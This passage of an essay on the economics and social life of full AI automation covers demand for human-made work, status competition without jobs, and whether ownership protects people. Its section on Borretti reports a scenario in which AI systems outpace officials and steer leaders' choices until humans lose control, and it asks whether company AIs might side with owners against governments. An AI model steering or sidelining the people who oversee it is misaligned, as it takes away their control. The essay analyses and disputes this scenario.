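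The preference for human-made work looks weaker when people have to spend time or money. For *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and showed it to more than 650 people. They reported in Stuff (2025) that people said they preferred stories by humans, but most spent as much time and money on the story when they believed AI had written it as when they believed a human had.

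Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market to test whether buyers prefer human work, with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 computer games. People designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and another AI model designed games by instructing the same agent. Buyers in the first study offered an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute instead of a basic version, and 37 cents to play a human-designed one. Games by professional designers and other creative workers also did worse than the AI's. Before seeing what the AI could do, these professionals had expected to beat it by 17 cents.

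Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. The AI's games were ahead by 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and by 6.0 cents when they did. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-made games either. Yet the designers had liked the work, and 81% were at least moderately proud of their games. After watching the AI design one, they made better games but took slightly less pride in them.

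Humans did little of the work on the "human-designed" games in this market. The AI agent wrote all the code, and an amateur typed only about 60 words per game. Buyers never met the designer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that familiarity between makers and buyers might have changed the result, and they aren't sure their finding extends to music or books. Their experiment seriously weakens the hope that a "made by a human" label will protect jobs in cheap digital products, but it is much less informative about demand for human nurses and baristas.

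Ben Thompson of Stratechery expects people to care who made something, even online. He thinks podcast listeners want to hear what a particular person thinks, and that occasional mistakes and "ums" are part of the appeal. An essay or podcast also, in his view, gives thousands of people something in common to talk about, whereas AI gives each user a different answer. He expects people to keep wanting human lovers and to court them with unique, imperfect things, because robot-made goods will impress nobody. For the same reason, he thinks a flood of good AI art will make human art more valuable.

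Thompson may be right about podcasts, but they won't create many jobs. One host can serve a million listeners, which is why his own business works so well. A crowd could also gather around an AI-made series if everyone watched the same one. To employ most people, human work will have to be like nursing or teaching, where one person can look after only a few others.

### New things to buy

In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell accepts that some work needs a human by definition. For example, employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, even if robots could play just as well. But he doubts that people will spend much of their income on such work.

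When Patel interviewed Imas and Trammell together in June 2026, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past who could see that singing required a human and transport didn't. That person might have predicted that machines would one day supply all the transport, yogurt and yurts anyone wanted, and that people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed negligible.

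In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell applied this to the evidence about rich households. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share spent on performers is still close to zero. Comparing rich and poor households today shows how people choose from the same list of products, but that list grows as societies get richer.

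The size of this effect could easily determine whether demand for human-made goods and services keeps people needed. The table shows the earlier household, which spends 46% of its budget on services, under the assumption that new machine-made products raise its spending on goods relative to services each time its budget grows tenfold.

| Growth in the household's budget | Services' share with no new products | If new products double relative spending on goods | If they triple it |
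|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Tenfold | 67% | 50% | 40% |
| Hundredfold | 82% | 54% | 34% |
| Thousandfold | 92% | 58% | 29% |

Imas agreed in the interview that the main question is how fast people find new uses for machines, and said economists have hardly any data on it. He argues in his essay that demand for relational goods will keep labor a substantial part of the economy, but in June he accepted that the labor share could fall to zero if new machine-made products appeared fast enough and nothing similar happened in human services.

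He also objects that singers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector includes teachers and doctors. He argues that most customers of the artisans who lost their jobs to factories could afford nothing beyond a functional shirt or chair, and that richer customers might choose differently.

Singers are a narrow example, but the growth of schools and hospitals doesn't show how much people would pay to keep a human, because no machine could have replaced their staff. Trammell says nothing has yet been completely automated. Even in computers and electronics, people earn about half the income once he counts the whole supply chain. Both economists therefore have only limited evidence from the past about how people will choose once machines can do everything.

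### An economy that doesn't want coffee

Another problem Patel raised in the interview is that people who pay each other for coffee and ballet also buy machine-made goods, so money leaves the human economy. Machines don't need coffee or ballet, and they can build factories and trade with one another without hiring anyone. The human share of the economy could therefore keep shrinking. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a future in which AI's decisions no longer follow human preferences.

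However, the machine economy could grow huge without making the human share tiny. The world has at least a trillion times as many transistors as it once did, yet Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing's share of the economy has been falling, because each extra transistor is worth much less. If people own the machines, the profits go to people, who can spend them on human-made services such as ballet.

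But owners may prefer to reinvest. Patel's example was Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell argued that some people always want more capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe or shape what others believe. They will save more than people who are satisfied sooner, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth, and nearly all their spending will go to machines.

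Imas replied that great industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and have ended up buying things and building libraries. He also expects saving to become less attractive if people have all the machine-made goods they want, because returns would fall. Trammell answered that relentless savers have existed before, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. That might stop happening if owners lived much longer. Trammell's argument seems hard to rebut over centuries, but it matters less to someone looking for work in the first few decades, when most owners would still have ordinary lifespans.

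### Could people stop preferring humans?

Imas says his argument works only if humans aren't like horses. Riders mainly wanted to get somewhere, so they gave up horses when something faster became available. He has often heard that people will likewise come to see AI therapists as better than human ones once they get used to AI therapists.

He tentatively answers that people who prefer human company are more likely to find partners and have children, so evolution should preserve the preference. But evolution takes many generations, and people could get used to AI therapists in ten years, so human therapists would lose their jobs before natural selection had any effect.

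Law may protect some human work even after the preference for it fades. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes work people value for a person's presence or for its human origin from work they value because someone takes responsibility for it. Many rules require a licensed human to take that responsibility, even when AI does the task. Trammell thinks such rules are temporary, because political systems run by AI, if much more efficient, will probably outcompete the others. But a rich country could afford human judges for a long time, so some of these jobs may last longer than he expects.

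People who value work because a human did it also need proof that a human did it. The buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's market couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart without labels. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that goods with proof of human origin will sell for higher prices as other goods become abundant. Café customers don't need such proof because they can see that the barista is human, at least until robots look like people.

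### Who would the customers be?

If the accountant and her neighbours each had a good income from a public fund or from shares, they could pay one another. She might teach an evening class and spend her earnings at a café, whose owner might hire a tutor. She would have many customers, so she wouldn't depend on any one of them.

The work would be very different if nearly all income went to a few owners. Suppose 1,000 owners receive all the income in a country with ten million other adults. Each owner would have to employ 10,000 people to give everyone a job. If each kept a staff of 100 cooks, tutors, trainers and nurses, they would employ 1% of the other adults. If the staff spent half their wages on other people's services, and those people did the same, and so on, employment at the same wages would reach only 2%.

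These jobs would resemble domestic service. In Britain before the First World War, more than a million people worked as servants, many of them living in their employers' houses with little time to themselves. Many later left for factories, shops and offices. Full automation would remove those alternatives, so a cook who fell out with his employer would have to hope that another of the 1,000 households wanted him. With ten million people competing for 100,000 places, most applicants would have little power to negotiate pay or treatment. A guaranteed income would help them a lot by letting them refuse bad jobs.

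The desire for exclusivity could make this arrangement worse. If an owner enjoys having what others can't have, a gifted tutor is worth more to him when she teaches nobody else's children. Imas expects this desire to create jobs, but in that case it would also give employers a reason to keep other people from using the service.

Relational workers would also have less political leverage than workers had in the past. If robots can do a nurse's medical tasks, striking nurses can withhold only their company. That would upset patients, but it would put far less pressure on a government than the general strike that defeated the Kapp Putsch.

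Imas says workers' share of income may well shrink even as spending moves towards the relational sector. He also told Lichtenberg that much depends on how fast the change comes. But in June he warned that slow change can do harm too, because it never becomes an emergency that forces governments to respond. His example was American telephone operators, who lost their jobs to machines between 1920 and 1940 and found other work, but for lower pay.

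His argument is weakest for poorer countries, whose workers could lose their export jobs to machines before they have enough money to buy from one another. They can't easily export relational services instead, because a haircut or a nurse's visit requires both people to be in the same place. Tourists can come to them, and some workers can emigrate, but only if richer countries let them in, as many already do with Filipino nurses.

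## What do people compete for when they need not work?

Suppose nobody hires the accountant again, but her public income arrives every month. Some people expect her to spend her free days trying to outrank her neighbours. No society has yet automated all its work. But several groups in the past gained little or no respect from working, and memoirs and ethnographies describe what they competed for.

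### Three groups that didn't look to work for respect

Collier compares the court of Louis XIV at Versailles, rich women in an American city in the 1980s, and working-class Italian Americans in Boston in the 1950s. Her main source for Versailles is the duc de Saint-Simon, who spent much of his life on lawsuits about precedence. One dispute was over whether magistrates could wear a certain ceremonial hat in front of dukes. Saint-Simon despised the king, partly for giving high ceremonial rank to his illegitimate children and partly for letting talented commoners run the government. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there, and whether anyone's clothes showed support for a faction.

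Saint-Simon was a disappointed man, but Collier finds that the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was open-minded, ambitious and an admirer of Voltaire, describe much the same life. Even the famous Paris salons were less intellectual than their reputation suggests. The historian Antoine Lilti read what the hostesses and guests wrote and found that they mostly exchanged political gossip.

Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class* (1984) describes women in a Midwestern city who grew up expecting never to have a job. They sat on the boards of the opera, the symphony and the hospitals, where they mainly raised money from other rich people. About a third disliked this but thought it was their duty. None cared much whether the work achieved anything, and one admitted that she was satisfied by the "illusion of being useful". They didn't want the charities' paid managers or clients to have much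 say. One woman from an equally grand family in another city had married into the group twenty years earlier and still called herself an outsider.

The people of Boston's West End had jobs but took little pride in them. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived there in 1957 and 1958. Most of the men did insecure manual work and spent their evenings with siblings, cousins and a few childhood friends. They won respect by being loyal and talking well. The group also punished people who were different, and might bully a boy for doing too well at school or wanting an office job. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against it, partly because they distrusted anyone who tried to lead them.

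Collier concludes that people can live meaningful lives without work, as long as their family or group respects them. But each member's behaviour then reflects on everyone else, so they watch one another closely and are careful about whom they let in. She calls the Midwestern women's life small rather than bad.

She also draws on Adam Smith, who thought commerce had made better friendships possible. People who had needed allies and relatives to survive could now support themselves by dealing with strangers, so they were free to choose friends they liked. The accountant's income would keep her independent in that sense. But if her friends were also her only source of respect, she might find it hard to disagree with them.

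### How far the comparison holds

All three groups had reasons to compete or conform that the accountant might not share. Courtiers depended on royal favour for lucrative positions, so a man who lost that favour could lose income as well as rank. The Midwestern women were defending positions they had inherited. The West Enders were poor, and Gans thought their distrust of outsiders was mostly a reasonable response to exploitative bosses and corrupt politicians. He expected the distrust to fade as conditions improved.

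Collier acknowledges much of this. She notes that Versailles grew out of centuries of feudal institutions, and that West Enders who wanted careers and suburban houses had left before Gans arrived. Those who stayed were probably unusually comfortable with conformity. She suspects the male citizens of the Gulf states may be a closer modern case, but she hasn't found a good ethnography of them.

Pensioners may be a more encouraging example, since most have secure incomes and many have time for friends, gardens and clubs without living like courtiers. However, they can still draw respect from their old careers, as a retired surgeon does among her neighbours. Someone born after full automation would have no such career. People also differ in how much they care about rank, and status-driven workers were the smallest group in Jacobs's survey.

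Much depends on whether anyone can take away what people need. The accountant can leave a choir that treats her badly if the law guarantees her income. But if 1,000 owners decide who gets what, people could get ahead only by pleasing them, and Versailles becomes a much better comparison.

### Competing for official approval

Some writers on the permanent underclass argue that poor people in China already live this way. The government pays a cash benefit called the *dibao* to people on low incomes, and about 75 million received it at its peak in 2011. Village and township officials help decide who qualifies. According to this argument, officials can't afford to pay everyone in need, so they favour people with good political and moral reputations.

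The best ways out of rural poverty also depend on other people's approval. A relative with connections may find a villager a job in the city, and Communist Party members earn roughly 10–25% more than comparable non-members. If AI did all the work, nobody could escape poverty by working harder, so people would have to compete for the favour of officials and the well connected.

The party members' higher pay is weak evidence for this, because the party may choose people who would have earned more anyway. Officials also don't only reward good behaviour. The political scientist Jennifer Pan found that local governments gave the *dibao* to people they expected to cause trouble, such as former prisoners, and used it to monitor them. This is a serious threat to agency, but not a competition for approval.

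A rich government could avoid most of the problem by paying everyone the same amount automatically, which would leave local officials nothing to decide about the payments. But it would still have to allocate whatever remained scarce. If officials chose who got the seafront flats or the places at the best schools, people would have good reason to seek their favor.

### A ladder for everyone?

A more hopeful prediction is that people will divide among many small contests, so that most can do well in at least one. Willemyns develops this idea in *At least you're likable*, in response to Imas's essay. She starts from "Nosedive", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which people rate every encounter out of five stars and their average rating determines their place in society. The characters are all sweet and dull because they are trying to climb the same ranking.

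Willemyns thinks real societies are closer to a set of what the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called fields, separate arenas such as cooking or academia, each with its own rules and idea of excellence. A junior academic doesn't much envy a hedge fund manager, because they aren't competing for the same things. This fits the Finnish experiment in which telling people their national rank had little effect on them. The internet created new fields by helping scattered enthusiasts, such as fans of marble racing, find one another. AI might create many more by making it cheap to produce things for tiny audiences.

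Competition can be harsh even in a fairly small field, though, as it was at Versailles. Willemyns follows René Girard, who thought that people quietly admire distant figures such as saints and celebrities but compete obsessively with those close to them. In a field of two hundred people, nearly everyone is close. She also expects small fields to have steep hierarchies, because readers who want advice on fountain pens can all follow the best reviewer and ignore the tenth-best.

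In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people judge how good they are at something by comparing themselves with others. A man who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150 feels like an expert in a village where everyone else sinks one, until a star player visits. People can protect their self-esteem by giving more weight to whatever they do well, which is easier when there are many ways to compare. A chapter on envy published by Econlib quotes Nozick's explanation of why equal incomes might not end envy. People would compare themselves in other ways, and with fewer ways left, each person would be less likely to find one in which they did well.

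Full automation, like equal incomes, could leave people with fewer ways to gain status. Today's economy has thousands of occupations, and people can gain status within each one, for example as the best plumber in town or a rising young lawyer. New games and hobbies would have to replace all of these before they increased the number of ways to gain status.

Nozick also seems to have exaggerated how much self-esteem depends on comparison. A pianist who masters a difficult sonata can be proud even if her neighbour plays it better. Gilabert accepts in *Self-Esteem and Competition* that competition can build self-esteem to some extent, but reports that research finds a strong tendency for competition to undermine it. If so, people might gain more from activities that nobody ranks than from more contests.

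### The arithmetic of many ladders

If people's positions on different status ladders are unrelated, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one of *n* ladders is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% for one ladder, 52% for seven and 88% for twenty, so with enough ladders nearly everyone would be in the top tenth of at least one.

But people who are healthy, confident and well connected tend to do well at several things. The table compares unrelated ladders with ladders on which one shared advantage explains half the differences between people. It assumes that the advantage and the results are both normally distributed. The last two columns show how people one standard deviation below and above the average in that advantage would do.

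| Number of ladders | Chance of a top-tenth place if ladders are unrelated | Chance if they share an advantage | Chance for someone with little of it | Chance for someone with much of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 21% |
| 7 | 52% | 35% | 2% | 81% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% | 5% | 99% |

If the same advantage helps people in all of twenty status competitions, their overall chance of succeeding in at least one is the same as it would be with seven unrelated competitions. People without that advantage most need another chance, but the twenty competitions do very little for them.

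If respect came mainly from personal relationships, charm might well be the advantage that high-status people shared. Willemyns says social skills are about as heritable as IQ, so rewarding them wouldn't obviously be less fair than rewarding intelligence. A reader replied that people can't improve both in the same way. Schools can teach mathematics to millions, but it is much harder to imagine institutions that teach charisma. Failing because people don't like you may also hurt more than failing because you are bad at accounting.

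The formula also wrongly counts contests people never enter. Nobody has time to compete seriously in twenty. If everyone joined one club, exactly a tenth of people would be in the top tenth of their club, no matter how many clubs existed. If everyone joined three, at most 30% could be in the top tenth of at least one.

More clubs would still create more first places. If a million people competed in 10,000 leagues of 100 instead of a single league, there would be 10,000 champions instead of one. That helps as long as the champions care about their own league and not about how they would do in the others. Nozick's basketball player, for example, was happy until he compared himself with someone better.

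Contests for esteem also need an audience. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, quotes the economist Herbert Simon's remark that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". AI could help everyone make a film, but it can't give viewers more time to watch. Suppose ten million people each spend an hour a day watching others in the group perform. If 1,000 stars attract half of that time, each star gets an average of 5,000 hours of attention a day and everyone else gets about half an hour. Choirs and dinner parties share attention more evenly, because each person can attend only one at a time.

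### Keeping success in one place from buying success elsewhere

Having many ways to gain status helps much less if people who succeed in one can buy status in the others. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that inequality within one part of life can be fair, but that using an advantage there to dominate people in other parts is not. If voters choose one citizen over another for office, the two are unequal in politics, but they remain equals overall if the office doesn't also bring the winner better medical care or better schools for her children.

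Walzer called this "complex equality". According to The New York Review of Books, he thought each kind of good has its own principle of fairness, which comes from a society's shared understanding of what the good is for. For example, most people think medicine should go to those who need it and a prize to whoever performed best. Walzer therefore wanted to block certain exchanges. *Justice requires equality for equals and unequality for unequals*, in the Claremont Review of Books, gives the example of using wealth to buy political office.

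Under such rules, the accountant could be much poorer than the 1,000 owners and still be their equal as a voter, a patient and a parent.

Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstands how money affects the meaning of goods, and is wrong to sort them mainly by whether people may sell them. Waldron offers a different explanation of why some sales are wrong, and thinks a society should question the meanings it has inherited. Questioning them seems especially important after full automation, since work strongly shapes the current understanding of what people deserve.

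Rich people can also gain status from their wealth without buying anything they shouldn't. Even if a law stops a billionaire from paying for votes, it can't stop people from flattering him. Bonfiglio, in *Scarcity After Scarcity*, expects one class to afford the gatherings worth attending and another to host and serve at them, "paid well, ranked beneath". Walzer's rules could help people keep their political influence, but they would be hard to introduce after people had lost it, because keeping money out of politics requires a government that the rich don't already control.

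### What happened to chess

Chess shows that people will keep competing at something after machines have become far better at it. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play* points out that nobody today can beat the chess program on their own phone, but interest in the game has grown. Chess.com had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026). Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026.

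Averre credits the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* for the boom, so computers' superiority may have had little to do with it. The number of accounts also overstates the number of active players. Still, the number of games played shows that millions of people enjoy a contest in which no human will ever again be the best.

Chess players also prefer to play against people. Twenty randomly chosen active members of another site, Lichess, had played an average of 3,662 games against humans and 41 against computers. The sample is tiny and human opponents are easy to find on the site, but the difference is large. Spectators seem to prefer human players too. *Escaping checkmate* (Edmonds, 2018) found that fans still wanted to watch flawed humans compete.

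Chess gives less reason to expect that competition will bring people status. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, told Averre that many newer fans have never been to a chess club and that most play a couple of games a day on their phones. Beating an anonymous stranger online may be fun, but it doesn't make a player's neighbours respect her. The president of the international chess federation wants players to have one official identity and rating for use on every platform. This would make competition easier to organise, but it would also show local champions exactly how many thousands of people are better than they are.

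Sam Kahn, a tournament chess player, thinks computers have taken the fun out of the game. In Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, he remembers players and onlookers gathering after a game to argue about what should have happened. Anyone could offer an opinion, though people deferred more to stronger players. After a recent game, his opponent typed the moves into a program while they queued for sandwiches, and it immediately listed their mistakes.

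Kahn also describes how suspicion of cheating has spread. Magnus Carlsen unexpectedly lost to Hans Niemann and concluded that Niemann must have had secret help from a computer. Nobody produced physical evidence, and Niemann sued Carlsen and others for $100 million. Kahn's claim that the fun has gone is hard to reconcile with 30 million games a day. But he may be right that clubs have lost something, and clubs gave ordinary players some standing among people they knew.

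Success at chess can also help people outside the game. In a British survey of 2,204 adults, 52.8% of senior managers and professionals said that seeing chess on a candidate's CV would make them more likely to choose that person over an equally qualified one, while 4.1% said less likely (ChessBase's *Chess on a CV wins 13 to 1 with senior managers* (2026)). World Chess, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in that result, and the managers were answering a hypothetical question. If they would hire this way in practice, part of the reward for playing chess today is an advantage in a job market that full automation would remove. But that advantage can't explain why most people play, since few of them are likely to be thinking about their CVs.

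### Artificial admirers

Someone has to be at the bottom of every status hierarchy, however many there are. In the essay *Rubber Souls*, Bjartus Tomas suggests filling those places with artificial "underpeople" who have no moral worth, perhaps because they aren't conscious. Humans could then enjoy feeling superior without anyone suffering for it.

One defender of the idea argues that it could work because people compare themselves with their own social circle, not the whole world. People are also easily persuaded that something is a person. They have treated animals and objects as people, and some now treat chatbots that way. Humans with the lowest status would have the strongest reason to try artificial company, and once used to it, they might not mind that it was artificial.

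Critics have said that giving people an underclass of machines to outrank is a stupid idea and probably bad for human character. One pointed out that farm and factory machines are already a permanent underclass without moral worth. Owning a tractor may raise a farmer's status among other farmers, but hardly anyone feels esteemed because he ranks above a machine.

Adding inferiors also doesn't change who ranks above a person. Suppose a woman ranks ninth in a group of ten friends, then gains ninety artificial friends who all rank below her. She is now in the top tenth of her circle, but the same eight people are still ahead of her. If being behind those eight bothered her, the artificial friends won't help much.

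Admiration is also worth less from someone who couldn't have withheld it. Chess players can already beat a weak program as often as they like, but the Lichess figures suggest that few want to spend their time that way. Artificial admirers would have to seem capable of real judgment, and the more convincing they were, the harder it would be to know whether they had feelings.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* proposes two principles that count against building AI admirers. Designers should make AI systems that people react to in ways that fit the systems' real moral status, and should avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear. An admirer that seemed like a friend but had no feelings would break the first principle. If such admirers did have feelings, their makers would have created a new underclass, whose members might be content only because they had been designed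 to be.

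## Is "join the elite or be left behind" a false dichotomy?

A dichotomy is a claim that each person must end up with exactly one of two options. It is false if people could have both, or something else instead. "You either work or raise children" is false for both reasons, because many people do both and some do neither.

The advice to join the elite while there is still time assumes that people will either own capital or have low status and little agency. Two related claims are that people must enhance themselves or be left behind, and that without meaningful work they will have only status games. All three could be wrong even if AI does nearly all paid work.

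### Owning shares without joining the elite

Many people are both workers and owners. Milanović and Gilman describe the extreme case, people who are near the top in both wages and capital income, but a nurse with a pension fund also earns wages and owns capital. Full automation would end her wages, but she would still have the fund.

Scott Alexander gives a similar answer to people who think they must get a job at an AI company. In *Open Thread 415* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that the main thing these companies' employees have is stock, which outsiders can buy too. When he wrote, outsiders could buy shares in Google but not directly in OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic has since gone public, and *It's Time to Build the Breakwater* (Kinder, 2026) calls its initial public offering the largest in history. The market valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

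Shares bring a claim on profits but very little control. At that valuation, $1,000 buys less than a billionth of Anthropic. According to Fortune's October 2026 article on Anthropic's dual-class shares, a trust elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. A small investor could make a lot of money from Anthropic and still have no more say in what it does than the accountant has.

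People who start with nothing could also become owners later, if they had an income to save. In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and guesses that money might grow a thousandfold in a year just after AI takes off. Someone who invested half the payment would have $25 million by the second year. Even at a 50% annual return, saving $25,000 a year would produce about $2.8 million in ten years. The saver would be rich, but still far behind someone who started with $1 billion, which would grow to $58 billion over the same period.

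### Would the owners be safe?

The writer Fernando Borretti disputes the other half of the dichotomy, the belief that owners will be all right. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), he argues that if there is a permanent underclass, billionaires will be in it too.

Borretti starts by imagining full automation by 2036 or sooner, with machines running the economy and the state enforcing property rights. Between the two is a thin layer of shareholders, some of whom are still called chief executives although AI makes the decisions. The machines can run the economy without these shareholders, and the state doesn't need them either because it can instruct the machines directly.

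Then a war starts, and the government wants the owners' factories. The owners sue, but they have no army, and the rest of the population already dislikes them. The government takes their shares and replaces the missile company's board with generals, and the AI that runs the company continues making missiles.

Governments today have a good reason not to seize companies. Owners and skilled staff who expect to lose what they earn will stop investing, work less or leave, so the government ends up with a worse company than the one it seized. Borretti points out that obedient AI would keep working just as hard for its new owner. This seems to be his best argument, because such AI would remove one of the main practical reasons for states to respect property, even if the rich had done nothing to provoke anyone.

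Rich people have turned out to be defenceless before. Many Japanese lords owed money to the Yodoya, a merchant family in Osaka. In 1705 the shogun's government confiscated the family's fortune, officially because they lived too grandly for merchants.

Borretti thinks the rich don't have much political power, and says this is the crux of his disagreement with most readers. Cohen (2025), by contrast, argues in the *Fordham Law Review* that the men who dominate the largest technology platforms have unprecedented power over politics and information, partly because they have used company law inventively to keep personal control. People who decide what voters see, and whose software the government runs on, might be able to stop a seizure without soldiers.

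It also matters whom the machines obey. Borretti assumes they will obey the state. But in an earlier essay, Alexander asks whether developers will instruct AI models to side with the parent company or the government when the two disagree. If a missile company's AI sided with its owners, the generals would find it harder to take over the board.

The political theorist James Burnham made a similar prediction in 1941. As Milanović and Gilman recount, he thought that the managers who knew how to run industry would take control of it through the state, and that any remaining capitalists would live in leisure while others made the decisions. Instead, managers got rich and became capitalists themselves. AI managers might not want to own shares, or might not be legally allowed to, so this needn't happen again. Still, Burnham's mistake is a reason to be careful about inferring that owners will lose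 their property because someone else does the work.

In Borretti's last step, the officials lose control as well. People need eight hours' sleep and have a fraction of the AI systems' knowledge. An AI could organise a counter-attack before anyone woke the president, so countries that leave more decisions to AI would win wars against countries that don't. He thinks leaders would eventually choose from a list of options that AI had written, and the AI would already have predicted which one they would pick. He answers the objection that democracies have often beaten autocracies by saying that a democracy of apes would still lose to an autocracy of humans.

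This is the argument from competition in *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied to war, and it has the same weakness. Governments don't always accept gains in speed. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Either country could break that agreement secretly, but it suggests rivals can see the danger.

Borretti's conclusion is also mostly about agency. The same government that took the owners' shares could use the profits to pay the accountant. She might live comfortably for decades. Borretti accepts this when he compares people's position to that of pets, though he adds that people have pets put down. And an owner who lost everything after thirty years would still have had thirty good years. So if Borretti is right, buying shares won't preserve anyone's power, but it could still let them live much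 better in the meantime.

### Could a little generosity be enough?

Alexander thinks the people who want to escape the underclass are worrying about an unlikely outcome. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), he compares the future to a map with a vast ocean, where AI kills everyone, a vast continent, where there is plenty for all, and a "tiny shoreline" between them, where a few oligarchs take everything. He says ordinary people would be fine even on the shoreline, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so at worst they would own a moon in one of his galaxies.

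That was partly a joke, and many readers disliked it. *Open Thread 415* restates the argument with numbers. If the economy grew a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million. People with no savings could live as well as they do now if 1% of all wealth went to them. If people colonised the solar system and the economy grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would be enough. For comparison, Alexander says Americans now redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

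The generosity this requires depends on how many owners there are and how rich they become. Suppose 1,000 owners have equal shares of everything after millionfold growth. Any one of them could provide for everybody by giving away 0.1% of his fortune. If each independently had a 1% chance of being that generous, at least one almost certainly would be. If a single person owned everything, the chance would be 1%. After hundredfold growth, one of the 1,000 owners could cover only a tenth of the cost, even by giving away his entire fortune.

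Alexander doesn't estimate the size of the shoreline, so it is harder to assess. His earlier essay gives better reasons to doubt that wealth would stay concentrated. For example, people can now defend low taxes on the rich by saying that growth depends on investors. Voters might find that much less convincing if the rich were idle and immortal. Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that governments would then shrink large fortunes through taxes. But this depends on elections still deciding who governs.

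Alexander concedes that people in the first industries AI takes over may have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them, and that this may last longer than their savings. He therefore thinks it is worth having some capital, and possibly worth being a real oligarch. In his view, though, going from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would bring little except pride.

The main problem with relying on generosity is that the giver can stop. Amodei's pledge, which is run by the organisation Giving What We Can, isn't legally binding. Owners who enjoy giving may also enjoy being obeyed, and could attach conditions to their gifts. They can also be very generous without giving up control. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which Fortune reports they can do without losing their 50.1% of the vote. So large gifts might remove most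 of the poverty people fear but do very little to reduce their dependence on the owners.

Alexander largely agrees. He calls coups, oligarchy and gradual disempowerment serious concerns, but says they are about democracy and freedom, not about whether a well-off software engineer will be poor. This is a fair answer to the people he was addressing, but it is less helpful to the accountant, who was never afraid of being poor.

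### Do law and democracy only serve capital?

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, objects that the two-class picture treats law and democracy as if they only served capital. If courts enforce ordinary people's rights and every citizen's vote counts equally, someone can have real agency without owning much. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he goes further and argues that AI could make people without capital more powerful than they are now.

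He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a factory makes $3 million from a process whose fumes do $400 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $4 million in total. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents could pay it $350 each to stop, and both sides would be better off. But if it also cost each resident $200 to organise and hire lawyers, the deal would leave them worse off, and the fumes would continue.

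Krier imagines that everyone will have a personal AI agent that negotiates for them based on what they want. If a billionaire wanted a public beach for a party, the residents' agents could form a coalition almost instantly, for pennies, and the billionaire would have to make an open offer to everyone who would lose access. Some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, would go to a vote in which money didn't count. Governments could give people vouchers for agents, much as Sweden does for schools.

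Even when bargaining costs little, it still favours people with money. The residents can stop the fumes only if they each have $350 to spare, whereas if they had a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them to pollute. Krier acknowledges that the way rights are first assigned affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs cash. He wants democratic politics to decide who starts with which rights.

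He also admits that no contract can bind a ruler, since there is nobody above the ruler to enforce it. He answers that public prices and automatic audits would make it harder to steal or take bribes unnoticed. The risk of exposure would restrain a government that fears voters or judges, but it might not restrain one that no longer needed its people.

In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Dorrell doubts that democratic institutions could withstand 30% annual growth combined with double-digit unemployment. They have never faced anything like that. But Krier seems right that a high capital share doesn't logically imply their collapse. People who predict two classes often assume that institutions will fail, and this assumption needs as much evidence as their economic claims.

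### Enhanced or left behind

People can benefit from powerful AI without changing themselves. They don't need a brain implant to take a medicine that an AI system discovered, and a tenant who hates haggling could let one of Krier's agents do it.

How much she gained would depend on the agent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of such agents, predicts that results will vary with how capable they are and whether they work across different companies' platforms or only within one. A letting website's own agent might not negotiate hard for a low rent. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's site adds that richer people would have better agents and could use them to outwit everyone else.

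Even so, a weaker agent can be much better than none. Suppose the tenant would pay up to $2,000 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept $1,600. If they never find each other, neither benefits. If their agents introduce them and the landlord's better agent negotiates a rent of $1,900, the landlord gains $300 a month and the tenant gains $100. The tenant gains less, but she isn't left behind in the sense of getting nothing.

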